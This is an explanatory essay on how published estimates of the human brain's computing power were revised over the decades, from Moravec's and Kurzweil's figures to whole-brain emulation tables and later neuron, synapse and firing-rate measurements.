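For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec replaced the switching estimate with his retina calculation, which gives 10^9 instructions per second for the retina alone (a million detections, ten times a second, at 100 instructions each). He counted a million detections because the retina's roughly 100 million neurons send their output through the million fibres of the optic nerve, each of which carries information about one small patch of the image (Moravec 1998, *Brains, Eyes and Computers*).

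The remaining step, from the retina to the whole brain, is where the figure changed. The two published totals are in this table, together with what a simple neuron count would give:

| How the retina is scaled up | Multiplier | Whole brain (instructions per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons (10^8 in the retina, 10^11 in the brain) | 1,000 | 10^12 |
| *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10,000 | 10^13 |
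| Volume, 1998 | 100,000 | 10^14 |

Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold, from 10^13 to 10^14 instructions per second. Accounts of his 1988 book disagree about its figure, but Moravec himself put it at 10^13. His calculation for the retina stayed the same. *Natural Language Processing* (1996), a conference paper on computing and language, still credited him with 10^9 instructions per second for the retina and 10^13 for the brain. The higher figure appears in his 1998 paper *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, which the journal received in December 1997.

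Moravec explained in 2004 that he had first scaled by neuron count and then switched to volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The neuron counts he gave in 1998 lead to 10^12, so his memory of the first method can't be quite right if he used those counts. He may have used others in 1988, or he may have compromised, since 10,000 is exactly halfway between the neuron ratio and the volume ratio on a logarithmic scale.

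Moravec based his case for volume on evolution in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), an online exchange in which the economist Robin Hanson and others questioned him. Two small neurons use about as much energy and material as one neuron twice the size, so he expected evolution to maximize useful computation per unit of volume, whatever the number of cells. A neuron with 10,000 synapses might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each.

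Ten years before his report with Bostrom, Sandberg objected to Moravec's comparison of the retina and the brain by volume. He thought the tissues were too different, since the retina is a thin, highly regular sheet and the cortex is densely connected. By his count, the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be one or two orders of magnitude too low, but he seems to have reversed the direction, because a smaller multiplier gives a lower figure, between 10^12 and 10^13.

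He also made a rough estimate of his own by grouping the neurons of the cortex into about 10^8 columns, each connected to 1 percent of the others, which gives 10^14 links. He assumed 100 spikes per second on each link and one instruction per spike, for a total of 10^16 instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

Moravec did not adopt the higher number. He no longer thought that counting switching events was a useful way to measure computation, although he had done it himself in the 1970s. He now cared about the result of the computation, "not the fuss in doing it". He also admitted that extrapolating from the retina could make his figure wrong in either direction. Evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into ordinary brain tissue, because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin, and his figure would then be too high. Or evolution may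 have found better designs in the rest of the brain, where tissue doesn't have to be transparent, which would make his figure too low.

The tenfold rise came from a judgement about which ratio to use, not from a new measurement of the brain, and Moravec could have made that judgement in 1988. Even his volume ratio of 100,000 is loose. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) describes the working layer of the retina as a tenth of a millimetre thick and two centimetres wide. If the patch is round, the brain is about 50,000 times as large. With 100 instructions per detection, the total would be 5 × 10^13, but by then he was allowing "a few hundred" and still arrived at almost 10^14. He called the calculation a "risky extrapolation" that would have to serve until something better came along.

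Moravec also checked the figure against the brain's memory. In 1998 he noted that computers usually have about one megabyte of memory for each million instructions per second. If each of the brain's 10^14 synapses stores about a byte, the brain holds 10^8 megabytes, which at the same ratio corresponds to 10^14 instructions per second. This agreement is weak support for the higher figure. Moravec acknowledged that people build computers with that ratio because it suits work at human speed, so the ratio reflects what customers need at least as much as how brains work.

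### Whether Moravec was rescuing a forecast

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who rejects brain-based forecasts in general, suggested a less innocent reason for the change. In a comment under his essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he wrote that Moravec may have been updating a wrong argument in 1998, after ten more years had made Moravec's earlier prediction look less likely.

Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, called this uncharitable and probably based on a misreading. He quoted a sentence from *Mind Children* in which Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to supply the required 10^13 operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to do the same by 2030. From the surrounding text, Christiano inferred that Moravec expected AI to have large effects on the world between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also works on AI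 forecasting, skimmed the book and found predictions of human-equivalent computing power on a personal computer in 40 years, or about 2028, and of machines better than people in every important way within 50. The pseudonymous writer gwern had already pointed out that, in the later paper, Moravec treated cheap hardware as a precondition for research to start in earnest and did not commit to how long that research would take.

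The dates mostly favour Christiano, because Moravec's hardware forecast was not failing when he raised his figure in the late 1990s. The earliest deadline in the sentence Christiano quoted was 2010. When Moravec submitted the higher figure in December 1997, that deadline was twelve years away, and the fastest computer ran at about 10^12, a tenth of his 1988 figure. The top-ranked computer passed 10^13 in 2002. In 2004, as Moravec noted, Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that ran at over 10^13 and cost about $6 million. His hardware forecast therefore came true years early, at little more than half the price he had predicted.

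He also remained hopeful about robots. He remembered the 1990s as the decade when they began to do things that had previously been impossible, such as driving long distances fast.

Raising the figure would also have delayed Moravec's forecast by only about three years. During his 1998 exchange with Hanson, he sketched a simple model in which a researcher's computer starts at 100 MIPS and doubles in power every year for the same money. It reaches his new figure, 10^8 MIPS, in about 20 years, and would have reached the old one, 10^7 MIPS, in about 17. The dates he predicted hardly changed. In 1988 he expected a $1,000 machine of human power by 2030, and in the later paper he expected cheap machines of that kind in the 2020s, because prices had begun to fall faster than before.

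Yudkowsky's suggestion has some merit. Moravec wrote that he had redone the calculation "taking into account the actual progress", so he was responding to the previous ten years in some way. He also knew that computers were catching up. In 1998 he described the largest supercomputers, at a few million MIPS, as "within striking distance" of human brainpower. If he had kept his estimate at 10^13, supercomputers would have reached it in 2002, and he would have had to explain why there was still no intelligent machine.

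But Moravec had an explanation that did not depend on the figure. He argued that nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of real people were available, so AI research would have to wait for affordable computing power. The 1988 forecast already included the $1,000 computer, which weakens the objection that he also moved the goalpost from the fastest computer to a cheap one.

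Later years provide a better test of whether Moravec raised his figure whenever machines reached it. Supercomputers passed 10^14 in 2005 and 10^15 in 2008, but Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, quotes him in 2009 still giving roughly 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

### Kurzweil's figures came down

Kurzweil's best-known early figure, 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, comes from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, but he had published it seven years earlier in a *Library Journal* column, *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence* (Kurzweil, 1992). He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. He compared the result with a specialised neural chip from the Japanese company Ricoh, which handled 128 million connections per second, about 150 million times too slow to match it.

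He expected a personal neural computer to close that gap by 2012. He assumed that the number of computing elements on a chip and the speed of each would both double every 18 months, making the chip four times as powerful each time. Over twenty years, that multiplies power by about 100 million, compared with about 10,000 if total power doubles every 18 months. According to the Foresight Institute's post, about $500 bought a couple of teraflops on a graphics card in 2009, three years before the deadline. That was about a ten-thousandth of what he had called for. His forecast of computer power, like Moravec's in 1976, was very far off.

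Kurzweil did not raise his figure, and at first he did not lower it much. In Edge's *The Singularity* he repeated his estimate of 20 million billion (2 × 10^16) calculations per second and expected that much computing to cost a thousand dollars in about twenty years. In *The Singularity Is Near*, in 2005, he gave 10^16, which is too close to the earlier figure to count as a change of mind. According to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, he now expected computers to reach the figure by 2020, eight years later than in his 1992 forecast, even though the requirement had halved.

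The same book contains Kurzweil's much larger figure of 10^19, for the computation needed to emulate the brain's parts. This is 500 times the 2 × 10^16 he gave six years earlier, in 1999, but he hadn't raised his estimate for a computer that only has to do the same work as the brain. He kept that at 10^16, on the grounds that models of brain regions need far less computation than a count of the neural components would suggest. His own calculation from the cerebellum gave 10^15, so 10^16 left a tenfold margin.

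In 2012 Kurzweil lowered his figure to 10^14. He kept it in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), according to a review by the blogger polymath07, *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024). The reviewer, a retired specialist in making programs run faster, noticed the change from 10^16. The new figure is a guess at what is enough. The reviewer reports that Kurzweil allowed for it being too low, writing that in that case there would soon be enough computing power to simulate the proteins in every neuron.

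The fastest computer passed Kurzweil's requirement of 10^16 in 2011, and he lowered it a hundredfold the next year. Someone who wanted to keep the brain ahead of computers would have raised it.

Kurzweil is an optimist about AI, though, which gives him a reason to lower his estimate of the brain's computing power. His forecasts depend on what ordinary buyers can afford, and in 2012 a $1,000 computer was still far below 10^16. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil calculates that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as it had when the 2005 book appeared, an increase of a little over four orders of magnitude. Lowering his figure for the brain closed the gap by another two, so about a third of the apparent progress towards the brain since 2005, measured in orders of magnitude, came from the revision.

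Kurzweil kept his dates when he lowered his figure a hundredfold from 10^16. He still expects human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity, his name for the merging of human and machine intelligence, around 2045. The line that polymath07 fitted to the book's chart of computing per dollar shows a tenfold gain about every five years. At that rate, a requirement a hundred times lower should be met about ten years sooner, so his dates should have moved if they depended on the figure.

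The later date originally depended quite directly on the brain figure. According to AI Impacts' reconstruction of the 2005 argument in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil estimated the combined computing power of all living human brains at about 10^26 calculations per second, or 10^16 for each of ten billion people. He chose the mid-2040s because the computing power produced each year would then be a billion times greater than that. With 10^14 per brain, the total would be a hundred times smaller, and computers would reach the same multiple of it earlier. Moravec raised his figure and Kurzweil lowered his, but neither moved his date much in response.

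### Counting the revisions

Three other people in the dated record also gave more than one figure. Sarpeshkar and Markram appear twice in the list of published estimates. Sandberg's 10^16 from 1998 can be compared with the 10^22 to 10^25 he used in 2009. Together with Moravec and Kurzweil, they made seven revisions:

| Author | Revision | Direction | Main reason | Fastest computer at the time (FLOP/s) |
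|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^12 (1976) to 10^13 (1988) | up | retina replaced switching neurons | 2 × 10^9 |
| Moravec | 10^13 (1988) to 10^14 (1998) | up | volume replaced a smaller ratio | 10^12 |
| Sarpeshkar | 2 × 10^15 (1997) to 6 × 10^16 (2010) | up | about 50 operations per signal | 3 × 10^15 |
| Sandberg | 10^16 (1998) to 10^22–10^25 (2009) | up | emulation, with a safety margin | 2 × 10^15 |
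| Markram | 10^18 (2012) to 4 × 10^29 (2018) | up | simulation down to molecules | 10^17 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 (1999) to 10^16 (2005) | down | function replaced a synapse count | 3 × 10^14 |
| Kurzweil | 10^16 (2005) to 10^14 (2012) | down | lower functional estimate | 2 × 10^16 |

Five revisions went up and two went down. The two largest increases, by Sandberg and Markram, came from changing the question. Both moved to simulating the brain's biology in fine detail, which takes more computing power however fast computers are. The clearest cases of someone answering the same question twice by similar methods are Moravec, who raised his figure tenfold in 1998, and Kurzweil, who lowered his a hundredfold in 2012.

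The timing is harder to reconcile with the idea that forecasters raised their figures because computers had caught up. In five of the seven cases, no computer had yet reached the author's old figure. The exceptions are Kurzweil, who lowered his figure in 2012, and Sarpeshkar, who raised his about thirtyfold in 2010, when the fastest computer had only just passed his 1997 figure. Sarpeshkar did not need a new discovery to raise it, since nobody in 1997 doubted that synapses learn. But much of the increase comes from converting synapse operations to FLOP/s, and his count of the signals themselves fell.

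Another forecaster did not raise his estimate when hardware caught up with it. In 2007 his book *Beyond AI* averaged Moravec's two figures on a logarithmic scale to get about 3 × 10^13, his best guess at what AI would need. He expected a $1,000 machine of that power around 2020. Two years later, graphics chips had improved so quickly that he thought a hobbyist could already build one, though not yet for $1,000. In a Foresight Institute post, he kept the same requirement and said he would be happy to try to run an AI on such hardware.

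Five people are too few to establish a general rule, and they are not the people a critic would most suspect of raising their estimates to stay ahead of computers. Moravec and Kurzweil expected machines to match the brain and looked forward to it. Sceptics who think machines will always fall short have more reason to keep raising their estimates, but they seldom publish one dated figure, let alone the two needed to show a change. Thagard, who disputed Kurzweil's and Moravec's forecasts, has only one entry in the record.

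## How simulating the brain brought in larger numbers

Estimates for simulating the brain in detail caused most of the rise between 2002 and 2012. Many of the large figures trace back to one table in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report, *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*.

### The Roadmap's table

Sandberg and Bostrom asked what it would take to copy a brain into software. Their criteria for success started with a complete inventory of the brain's parts and rose to an emulation that keeps most of one particular person's memories and skills. They set aside three further criteria as poorly understood and hard to test: consciousness, personal identity and whether the emulation could fill a human role, such as doing a normal job. The table therefore shows the computing power needed to copy a brain, and they did not offer it as an estimate of what a person's work would require.

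Each figure is the number of things to track, times operations per update, times updates per second. At the metabolome level, which includes the brain's chemistry, the authors divided the neurons into 10^16 compartments, small stretches of cell that a computer can treat as uniform. In each compartment the computer follows the concentrations of 100 substances, which makes 10^18 quantities. Each takes 1,000 operations to update, 10,000 times a second:

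*10^18 × 10^3 × 10^4 = 10^25 FLOP/s*

The table below shows this multiplication for the three levels people quote most. At the spiking level, the computer tracks when neurons fire and the state of their connections. The electrophysiology level adds the voltages, currents and ion concentrations inside each cell.

| Level | Things to track | Operations per update | Updates per second | Product | Published figure |
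|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^19 | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments, with 10 variables each | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 or 10^23 | 10^22 |
| Metabolome | 10^16 compartments, with 100 substances each | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 | 10^25 |

The spiking figure is ten times smaller than its own inputs imply. Carlsmith also remarked that it seems inconsistent with the method in the rest of the table. The figure would be right for 10^14 connections, the low end of the usual synapse count, so a change in the synapse count between drafts may explain the gap. The electrophysiology figure has a similar problem. It is correct if each compartment counts once, but the paper counts every variable separately at the metabolome level, and doing the same here gives 10^23. The paper also puts the computation at 1,000 operations per millisecond, which would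 lower the total to 10^21.

This matters to anyone who treats 10^18 as a measurement of the brain, but it mattered little for their purpose. They called the numbers "quite debatable" and noted that a tenfold change would shift their dates by only about five years.

People quote these three levels rather than the other eight because of an informal poll of participants at the May 2007 workshop in Oxford on how much detail an emulation would need. The consensus was somewhere from the spiking level to the metabolome. Two people were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought the first emulations might have to track the states or locations of protein complexes, at 10^27 to 10^30 FLOP/s, although later ones could run mostly at the two least computationally demanding of the three consensus levels. The report's acknowledgements list thirteen participants, including several philosophers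 and an economist. The poll was a reasonable way to choose the focus of a first draft, but it is weak support for a figure that others would repeat for years.

The poll was also about the first successful emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom expected early emulations to need more detail than mature ones, because nobody would yet know which details they could safely leave out. The figures therefore tend to be high even as estimates of the computing power needed to copy a brain.

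### Where the exaflop came from

A year after the Roadmap, a group at IBM led by Dharmendra Modha arrived at the same number, an exaflop (10^18 FLOP/s), by a different method. The group had simulated a network of a billion neurons and ten trillion synapses, roughly the size of a cat's cortex, on a supercomputer with 147,000 processors. According to The Register's *IBM lab builds computerized cat brain* (2009), the network was 4.5 percent of the size of the human cortex and ran 83 times slower than real time on a machine delivering 0.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The group concluded that a simulation at human scale and in real time would need more than an exaflop.

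One can check that by multiplying the machine's speed by 83, to make up for the slowness, and dividing by 0.045, to bring the network up to full size:

*0.5 × 10^15 × 83 ÷ 0.045 ≈ 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s*

The agreement with the Roadmap is partly luck. The Roadmap's inputs give 10^19, and IBM's figure covers only the cortex.

IBM's exaflop figure was the computing power needed to run a particular program at a larger size. Modha presented the simulator as a scientific tool for studying how the brain behaves, not as an attempt to build something that acts like a cat. CRN's *IBM Simulates A Cat's Brain* said that the program could not replicate an animal's behaviour, but it also quoted the group's abstract, in which real-time human-scale simulations "appear inevitable". Modha (2009), in *The Cat is Out of the Bag and BlueMatter*, described the work as progress towards a computer that "simulates the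 way the brain works" and as a sign that a "cognitive computing chip" was feasible. A casual reader could easily conclude that an exaflop computer would think like a person.

Three years later the group ran a much larger network, with 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses, on a machine called Sequoia. According to KurzweilAI's *human-scale neural network simulation*, it ran 1,542 times slower than real time. Sequoia's Linpack speed was about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, so running the network in real time would take 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s by the same kind of scaling, about 25 times the earlier figure. The increase came from IBM's choice of network, which had six times as many neurons as a human brain, and not from a discovery that the brain was more powerful. IBM said in the abstract that the network was not a biologically realistic simulation of a human brain.

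The neuroscientist Henry Markram, who founded the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, was also aiming for an exaflop computer. His 2012 estimate of 10^18 was for simulating the brain's cells. His 2018 estimate of 4 × 10^29, for simulating its molecules, falls between the Roadmap's figures for the states of protein complexes and for their locations.

### From the cost of a copy to the speed of a brain

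In April 2015 Grace set out to find when a computer as powerful as the brain would become affordable. She used five estimates, and worked out what each would cost to run at the prices of the day:

| Source | Estimate (FLOP/s) | Cost per hour in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, converted from MIPS | 3 × 10^13 | $3 |
| Kurzweil | 10^16 | $1,000 |
| Roadmap, spiking network | 10^18 | $100,000 |
| Roadmap, electrophysiology | 10^22 | $1 billion |
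| Roadmap, metabolome | 10^25 | $1 trillion |

The list's median is 10^18. People sometimes quote an exaflop as AI Impacts' median for the brain, probably because of this list, since the group's survey page gives only a range. The median is this high because the list counts the Roadmap three times, using three rows of one table. If the Roadmap counted once, at any of its three levels, the median would be Kurzweil's 10^16, which is a hundred times lower.

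Grace labelled the Roadmap's figures as the processing needed to emulate a brain. She then combined all five to conclude that "human-level hardware" cost between $3 and $1 trillion an hour. A month later, in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, Grace (2015) noted that emulating a brain is different from replicating what it does. But AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* (2015), a reference page that the group last updated in 2017, does not make this distinction beside its range. It describes the brain as "estimated to perform" between 10^13.5 and 10^25 FLOPS.

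Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a computer might have to perform 10^25 operations per second to simulate a brain if it tracked a hundred substances in every small stretch of every neuron. Nobody had estimated that the brain itself performs that many operations, but the figure was restated as if it described the brain rather than the simulation.

A reader's comment under AI Impacts' survey page illustrates how much the computing power needed to simulate a system can differ from the useful computation the system does. Simulating a few large molecules and a couple of thousand smaller ones in real time takes an extremely powerful computer, while a cheap chip from the early 2000s can perfectly imitate the Z80, a simple processor running at 3.5 MHz. This doesn't mean that the molecules do more useful computation than the Z80.

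The K computer, the first machine to pass Kurzweil's 10^16, is a real example of how the mix-up produces a rise. Researchers later used it to simulate a human-sized cerebellum with 68 billion neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the simulation ran 578 times slower than real time. Multiplying the machine's theoretical peak of 1.13 × 10^16 FLOP/s by 578 gives about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s to simulate the cerebellum alone in real time, or about 10^8 FLOP/s per neuron.

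Kurzweil had also started from a cerebellum simulation, and he got 10^4 calculations per second for each neuron. The later team's figure was ten thousand times higher, partly because the team wanted realistic cells and synapses. The figure was also based on the machine's peak speed, which overstates the arithmetic the simulation needed because a large machine's processors spend much of their time waiting for data. Nobody argued from these figures that the requirement had risen that much just after computers met it.

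### Did people turn to simulation because computers were catching up?

Large simulation figures were published even when computers were still far behind, which suggests that estimates did not rise as computers caught up. In April 1985, John Stevens estimated in the magazine *Byte* what it would take to simulate the nerve cells of the retina. Simulating ten milliseconds of one cell's activity would take a Cray supercomputer at least several minutes, because it would have to solve about 500 equations a hundred times. The whole retina, with ten million or more cells, would take at least 100 years.

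Stevens did not convert this into operations per second, but the conversion can be done roughly. A Cray of the period managed something like 10^8 operations per second, so in 100 years it would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations. That is enough to simulate a hundredth of a second of activity, so simulating one retina in real time would take about 3 × 10^19 operations per second. Three years later, Moravec estimated 10^9 operations per second for the same organ. Both estimates date from the 1980s, but they differ by a factor of about 30 billion because Stevens was estimating the computation needed to simulate the cells, and Moravec the computation needed to run a program that detects edges and motion.

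Scaling Stevens's estimate for the retina up to the whole brain, with either of the multipliers Moravec used, gives 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^24, more than the Roadmap's figure for electrophysiology. The fastest computers at the time ran at around 10^9, so a much smaller estimate would still have put the brain out of their reach.

Sandberg and Bostrom are also unlikely to have raised the Roadmap's estimates to keep emulation out of reach. Their table includes the estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for tracking groups of neurons, and they noted in a footnote that Roadrunner had reached that speed in May 2008. They hoped emulation would work, and concluded that if simulating the brain at the level of electrophysiology was detailed enough, computers should be able to run a human brain before the middle of the century. Modha's group, which called its goal inevitable, had no more reason than they did to put it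 out of reach.

Faster computers probably encouraged the change of subject by making such simulations possible. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that large brain models had only recently become practical, so there was too little history to work out a trend.

The charge of moving the goalposts fits some readers of these estimates better than the people who made them. Someone who accepted 10^16 as enough for human ability, watched computers pass it, and then cited an exaflop as the real requirement would have done this, whether or not they noticed that the second number was for simulating the brain. We can't tell from the dated estimates how many people did so.

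### What emulation is expected to cost now

Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues again estimated the computing needed to simulate the brain, and comparing their results with the earlier ones is a way to check whether emulation estimates have themselves risen. They considered two kinds of simulation. In the simpler one, each neuron is a single unit that adds up its inputs, leaks some of the charge away and fires at a threshold. In the more complex one, each neuron has five compartments with realistic ion channels, and synapses grow temporarily stronger or weaker with use.

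They found that a modern graphics chip could simulate a fly's brain, a small cluster a mouse's, and a very large cluster a human's. They judged that a system like xAI's Colossus would be big enough for the human brain. Its 100,000 chips could in theory exceed 10^20 operations per second, so both simulations should need roughly that much or less. These are 16-bit operations, which take much less computing work than the 64-bit operations of the Linpack test, so 10^20 is easier to reach on Colossus than it would be in the TOP500.

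Max Schons, one of the report's authors, writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a simple model neuron needs one to ten million operations per second. For 86 billion neurons, that comes to about 9 × 10^16 to 9 × 10^17 operations per second. This range is slightly below the Roadmap's published figure for a spiking network and well below the 10^19 that the Roadmap's inputs imply.

The estimate for the more complex simulation is also lower than the one for its nearest equivalent in the Roadmap, by a factor of at least a hundred. This comparison is less fair because the two differ in detail. The simulation has five compartments per neuron, or about 4 × 10^11 in the whole brain, while the Roadmap's electrophysiology level had 10^15, over two thousand times as many. The later authors warn that highly detailed models could need hundreds of compartments per neuron, and that the computing power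 required would rise in proportion. Neither of their simulations includes the slow chemical signals that adjust whole groups of neurons, or the lasting changes in synapses that store memories, so an emulation of either kind could not learn anything new. They present the two as reference points, and neither is an upper limit.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that updating a synapse only when a spike arrives, instead of at every time-step, would reduce the computing power needed by another couple of orders of magnitude. The reduction is smaller in dense networks where many neurons fire at once, and the more realistic cell models are hard to adapt because their voltages change continuously.

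The memory of leading supercomputers has grown far more slowly than their speed. From the Earth Simulator in 2004 to El Capitan in 2024, speed rose about 42,000-fold but memory only about 540-fold. Schons estimates that the simplest human-scale simulation would take 20,000 graphics chips, which would spend most of their time moving data. The closest attempt so far, by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, used about 14,000 chips to simulate 86 billion simple neurons and ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. The team gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of its real number of synapses and had to guess the wiring from brain scans. Scaling that run up to real time, as IBM did with its cat-sized network, would give a figure that depended heavily on how fast the chips could exchange data.

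Zanichelli and colleagues still cite the Roadmap's full range of possible requirements, 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, which faster computers have not narrowed. To learn which biological details matter, they propose starting with worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies. Researchers would record activity, wiring and molecules in the same animal, then test how much of that detail a model needs to behave like that animal.

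## What was learned about synapses and firing rates

Synapse-counting estimates depend more on quantities that neuroscientists can measure than emulation estimates do, so discoveries about the brain ought to change them. Emulation estimates depend mostly on how much detail someone chooses to simulate. The inputs to a synapse-counting estimate are the number of neurons, the synapses per neuron, the average firing rate and the operations per signal. Since the 1980s, the neuron count has hardly changed and the synapse count has stayed uncertain, but estimates of the average firing rate have fallen by a factor of ten or more.

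### Neurons

Textbooks long put the number of neurons in the human brain at 100 billion, but nobody seems to have counted them. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel asked colleagues for the source and found only hearsay. In BrainFacts' *How Many Neurons Are in the Brain?* she recalls that "everybody thought that everybody else had already figured this out".

Counting cells in thin slices and scaling up can easily give a wrong total, because neurons are much denser in some regions than in others. Herculano-Houzel instead dissolved the brain's cell membranes, which left the nuclei floating in an even mixture. She then counted the neurons' nuclei in a small sample and multiplied up to the full volume. According to Live Science's *Human Brain Loses Billions of Neurons in New Analysis*, the work used the brains of four men aged 50 to 71. Azevedo and colleagues reported an average of 86 billion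 neurons in 2009, give or take 8 billion, and about as many other cells.

Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, compared studies and argued that the figure of 86 billion neurons can't be properly justified. He put the true number between 61 and 99 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the count against criticism of its small sample and its method.

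The disagreement over the number of neurons hardly matters for brain compute estimates. Replacing 100 billion neurons with 86 billion lowers an estimate by 14 percent, and even 61 billion would lower it by only 39 percent, or a fifth of an order of magnitude. Von Neumann and Freitas assumed 10 billion neurons, which was too low by a factor of about nine, but Bostrom and Kurzweil already used 100 billion.

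The location of the neurons matters more. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, reports that only 16 billion of them, or 19 percent, are in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Most of the others are in the cerebellum. The main measurements of synapses and firing rates come from the cortex and the hippocampus, a region important for memory, so applying them to the whole brain requires extrapolation.

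### Synapses

Synapses are much harder to count than neurons. Carlsmith cites Pakkenberg and colleagues, who point out that synapses are only 200 to 500 nanometres across, too small to see without an electron microscope, and that they start to decay soon after death. Researchers count them in tiny samples of tissue and multiply to estimate the total.

In *On human nanoscale synaptome*, Nowinski (2024) collected published figures that range from 1,000 synapses per neuron, a common textbook value, to about 30,000. The high figure comes from a study of 158 neurons across the six layers of the cortex. In that study, the average per neuron was about 16,000 in one layer, 57,000 in another, and 100,000 in the top layer, where the sample had only five neurons.

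Part of the disagreement is about how to count synapses. A synapse joins two neurons, so adding up every neuron's connections in both directions counts each synapse twice. Nowinski therefore halved the product of the number of neurons and the number of synapses per neuron, but Bostrom, Kurzweil and Tegmark did not. His lowest inputs (30 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each) give 1.5 × 10^13 synapses, and his highest (138 billion with 30,000 each) give about 2 × 10^15.

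Figures for the cortex alone agree better. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) used a density of 700 million synapses per cubic millimetre, or 17,500 per neuron, which gives about 3.3 × 10^14 synapses in a cortex of 475,000 cubic millimetres. Another count that Nowinski cites is 1.5 × 10^14. Applying 17,500 synapses per neuron to all 86 billion neurons in the brain gives 1.5 × 10^15, but that assumes neurons in the cerebellum have as many synapses as those in the cortex.

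Most published synapse totals fall between 10^14 and 10^15, the range Carlsmith used. The six authors who counted synapses before 2000 assumed anything from 10^13 to 10^16. Authors have since dropped the most extreme values, but the centre of the range has not moved. The median of the six early figures is about 3 × 10^14, which is also the middle of Carlsmith's range on a logarithmic scale.

A program might not have to handle every synapse separately. *Parallel synapses with transmission nonlinearities enhance neuronal classification capacity*, a 2025 paper, cites evidence that one neuron often contacts another through several synapses at once. In part of the rat cortex, researchers have found four to six synapses between connected cells. If these parallel synapses all did the same thing, a program could merge them into one stronger connection and do much less computation. But each may have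 its own strength and way of changing, and the paper argues that a neuron can tell more patterns apart when its parallel synapses transmit signals nonlinearly. The finding could therefore lower the estimate severalfold or leave it unchanged.

### How many spikes the brain can afford

Early authors assumed that each synapse receives between about 10 and 200 signals per second. The higher values are closer to a neuron's maximum firing rate than to its average. In slices of human cortex, some neurons can fire more than 300 times a second. Kurzweil's figure of 200 also looks like a maximum. In his 2005 book he assumed that a connection needs five milliseconds to reset, which would limit it to 200 signals a second.

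Lennie worked out the average from the brain's energy supply, much as one might estimate how far a fleet of taxis drives from its fuel bill. When a neuron fires, charged atoms (ions) flow across its membrane and across the membranes of the cells it signals to. The cells then have to pump the ions back, using ATP, the molecule that serves them as fuel. The budget for the human cortex looks like this:

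| Item | ATP molecules |
|---|---|
| Total supply per minute | 3.4 × 10^21 |
| Used by the ion pumps per minute | 1.7 × 10^21 |
| Needed per minute to keep resting cells charged | 1.3 × 10^21 |
| Left for spikes per minute | 3.9 × 10^20 |
| Pumping after one spike | 2.2 × 10^9 |

The total comes from brain scans that measure how fast the cortex burns sugar. The pumps' share comes from experiments with a drug that stops them, which cuts energy use by about half. The cost of a spike comes from a detailed study of rat neurons, which Lennie scaled up because human neurons have longer fibres and more synapses. About half of the cost arises at the synapses that receive the signal. Dividing the energy left for spikes by the cost of a spike and by the cortex's 19 billion neurons gives the average rate:

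*3.9 × 10^20 ÷ 60 seconds ÷ 2.2 × 10^9 ÷ 1.9 × 10^10 ≈ 0.16 spikes per second*

That is one spike every six seconds. At 1.8 spikes per second, the cortex alone would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 it would use more than the whole body. At 100, the rate Bostrom and Dix assumed, the cortex would need 79 times its normal energy supply.

Individual neurons can still fire fast as long as few do so at once. If a strong signal is 10 spikes in a fifth of a second, the cortex has enough energy for one neuron in 312 to send such a signal at any moment, provided the rest stay silent. Looking at a rich, flickering image raises sugar use in the visual cortex by about half, but Lennie thought it likely that even then only about one neuron in 63 there was firing this fast.

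### How far the energy argument can be trusted

The subtraction is the weak point in Lennie's estimate, because the energy left for spikes is the small difference between two large numbers. A modest error in either number changes that difference a lot. Lennie's supplement shows that the pumps' share of the cortex's energy has a large effect on the rate, although he wrote that no single source of error would. Published values for that share run from 40 to 60 percent. The rate falls to 0.02 spikes per second at 40 percent and rises to 0.30 at 60 percent.

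The argument is much better at ruling out high rates. Lennie also tried fairly extreme assumptions, all of which lowered the energy needed per spike or raised the energy available, and got a rate of 0.94 per second. AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) points out that other researchers attribute 47 to 80 percent of the energy to spikes or signalling, compared with about 13 percent in Lennie's estimate. The difference probably comes from scaling between rodents and humans, a step in which AI Impacts had little confidence. But even if spikes used all of the cortex's energy, the rate would rise only about eightfold, to 1.3 per second.

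Lennie gives the energy used by a spike as 2.4 × 10^9 ATP molecules in one place and 2.2 × 10^9 in another. The higher figure includes releasing and recycling the chemicals that carry the signal between cells, and that energy is separate from the pumps' share. AI Impacts also noticed the difference but mistook it for a small error.

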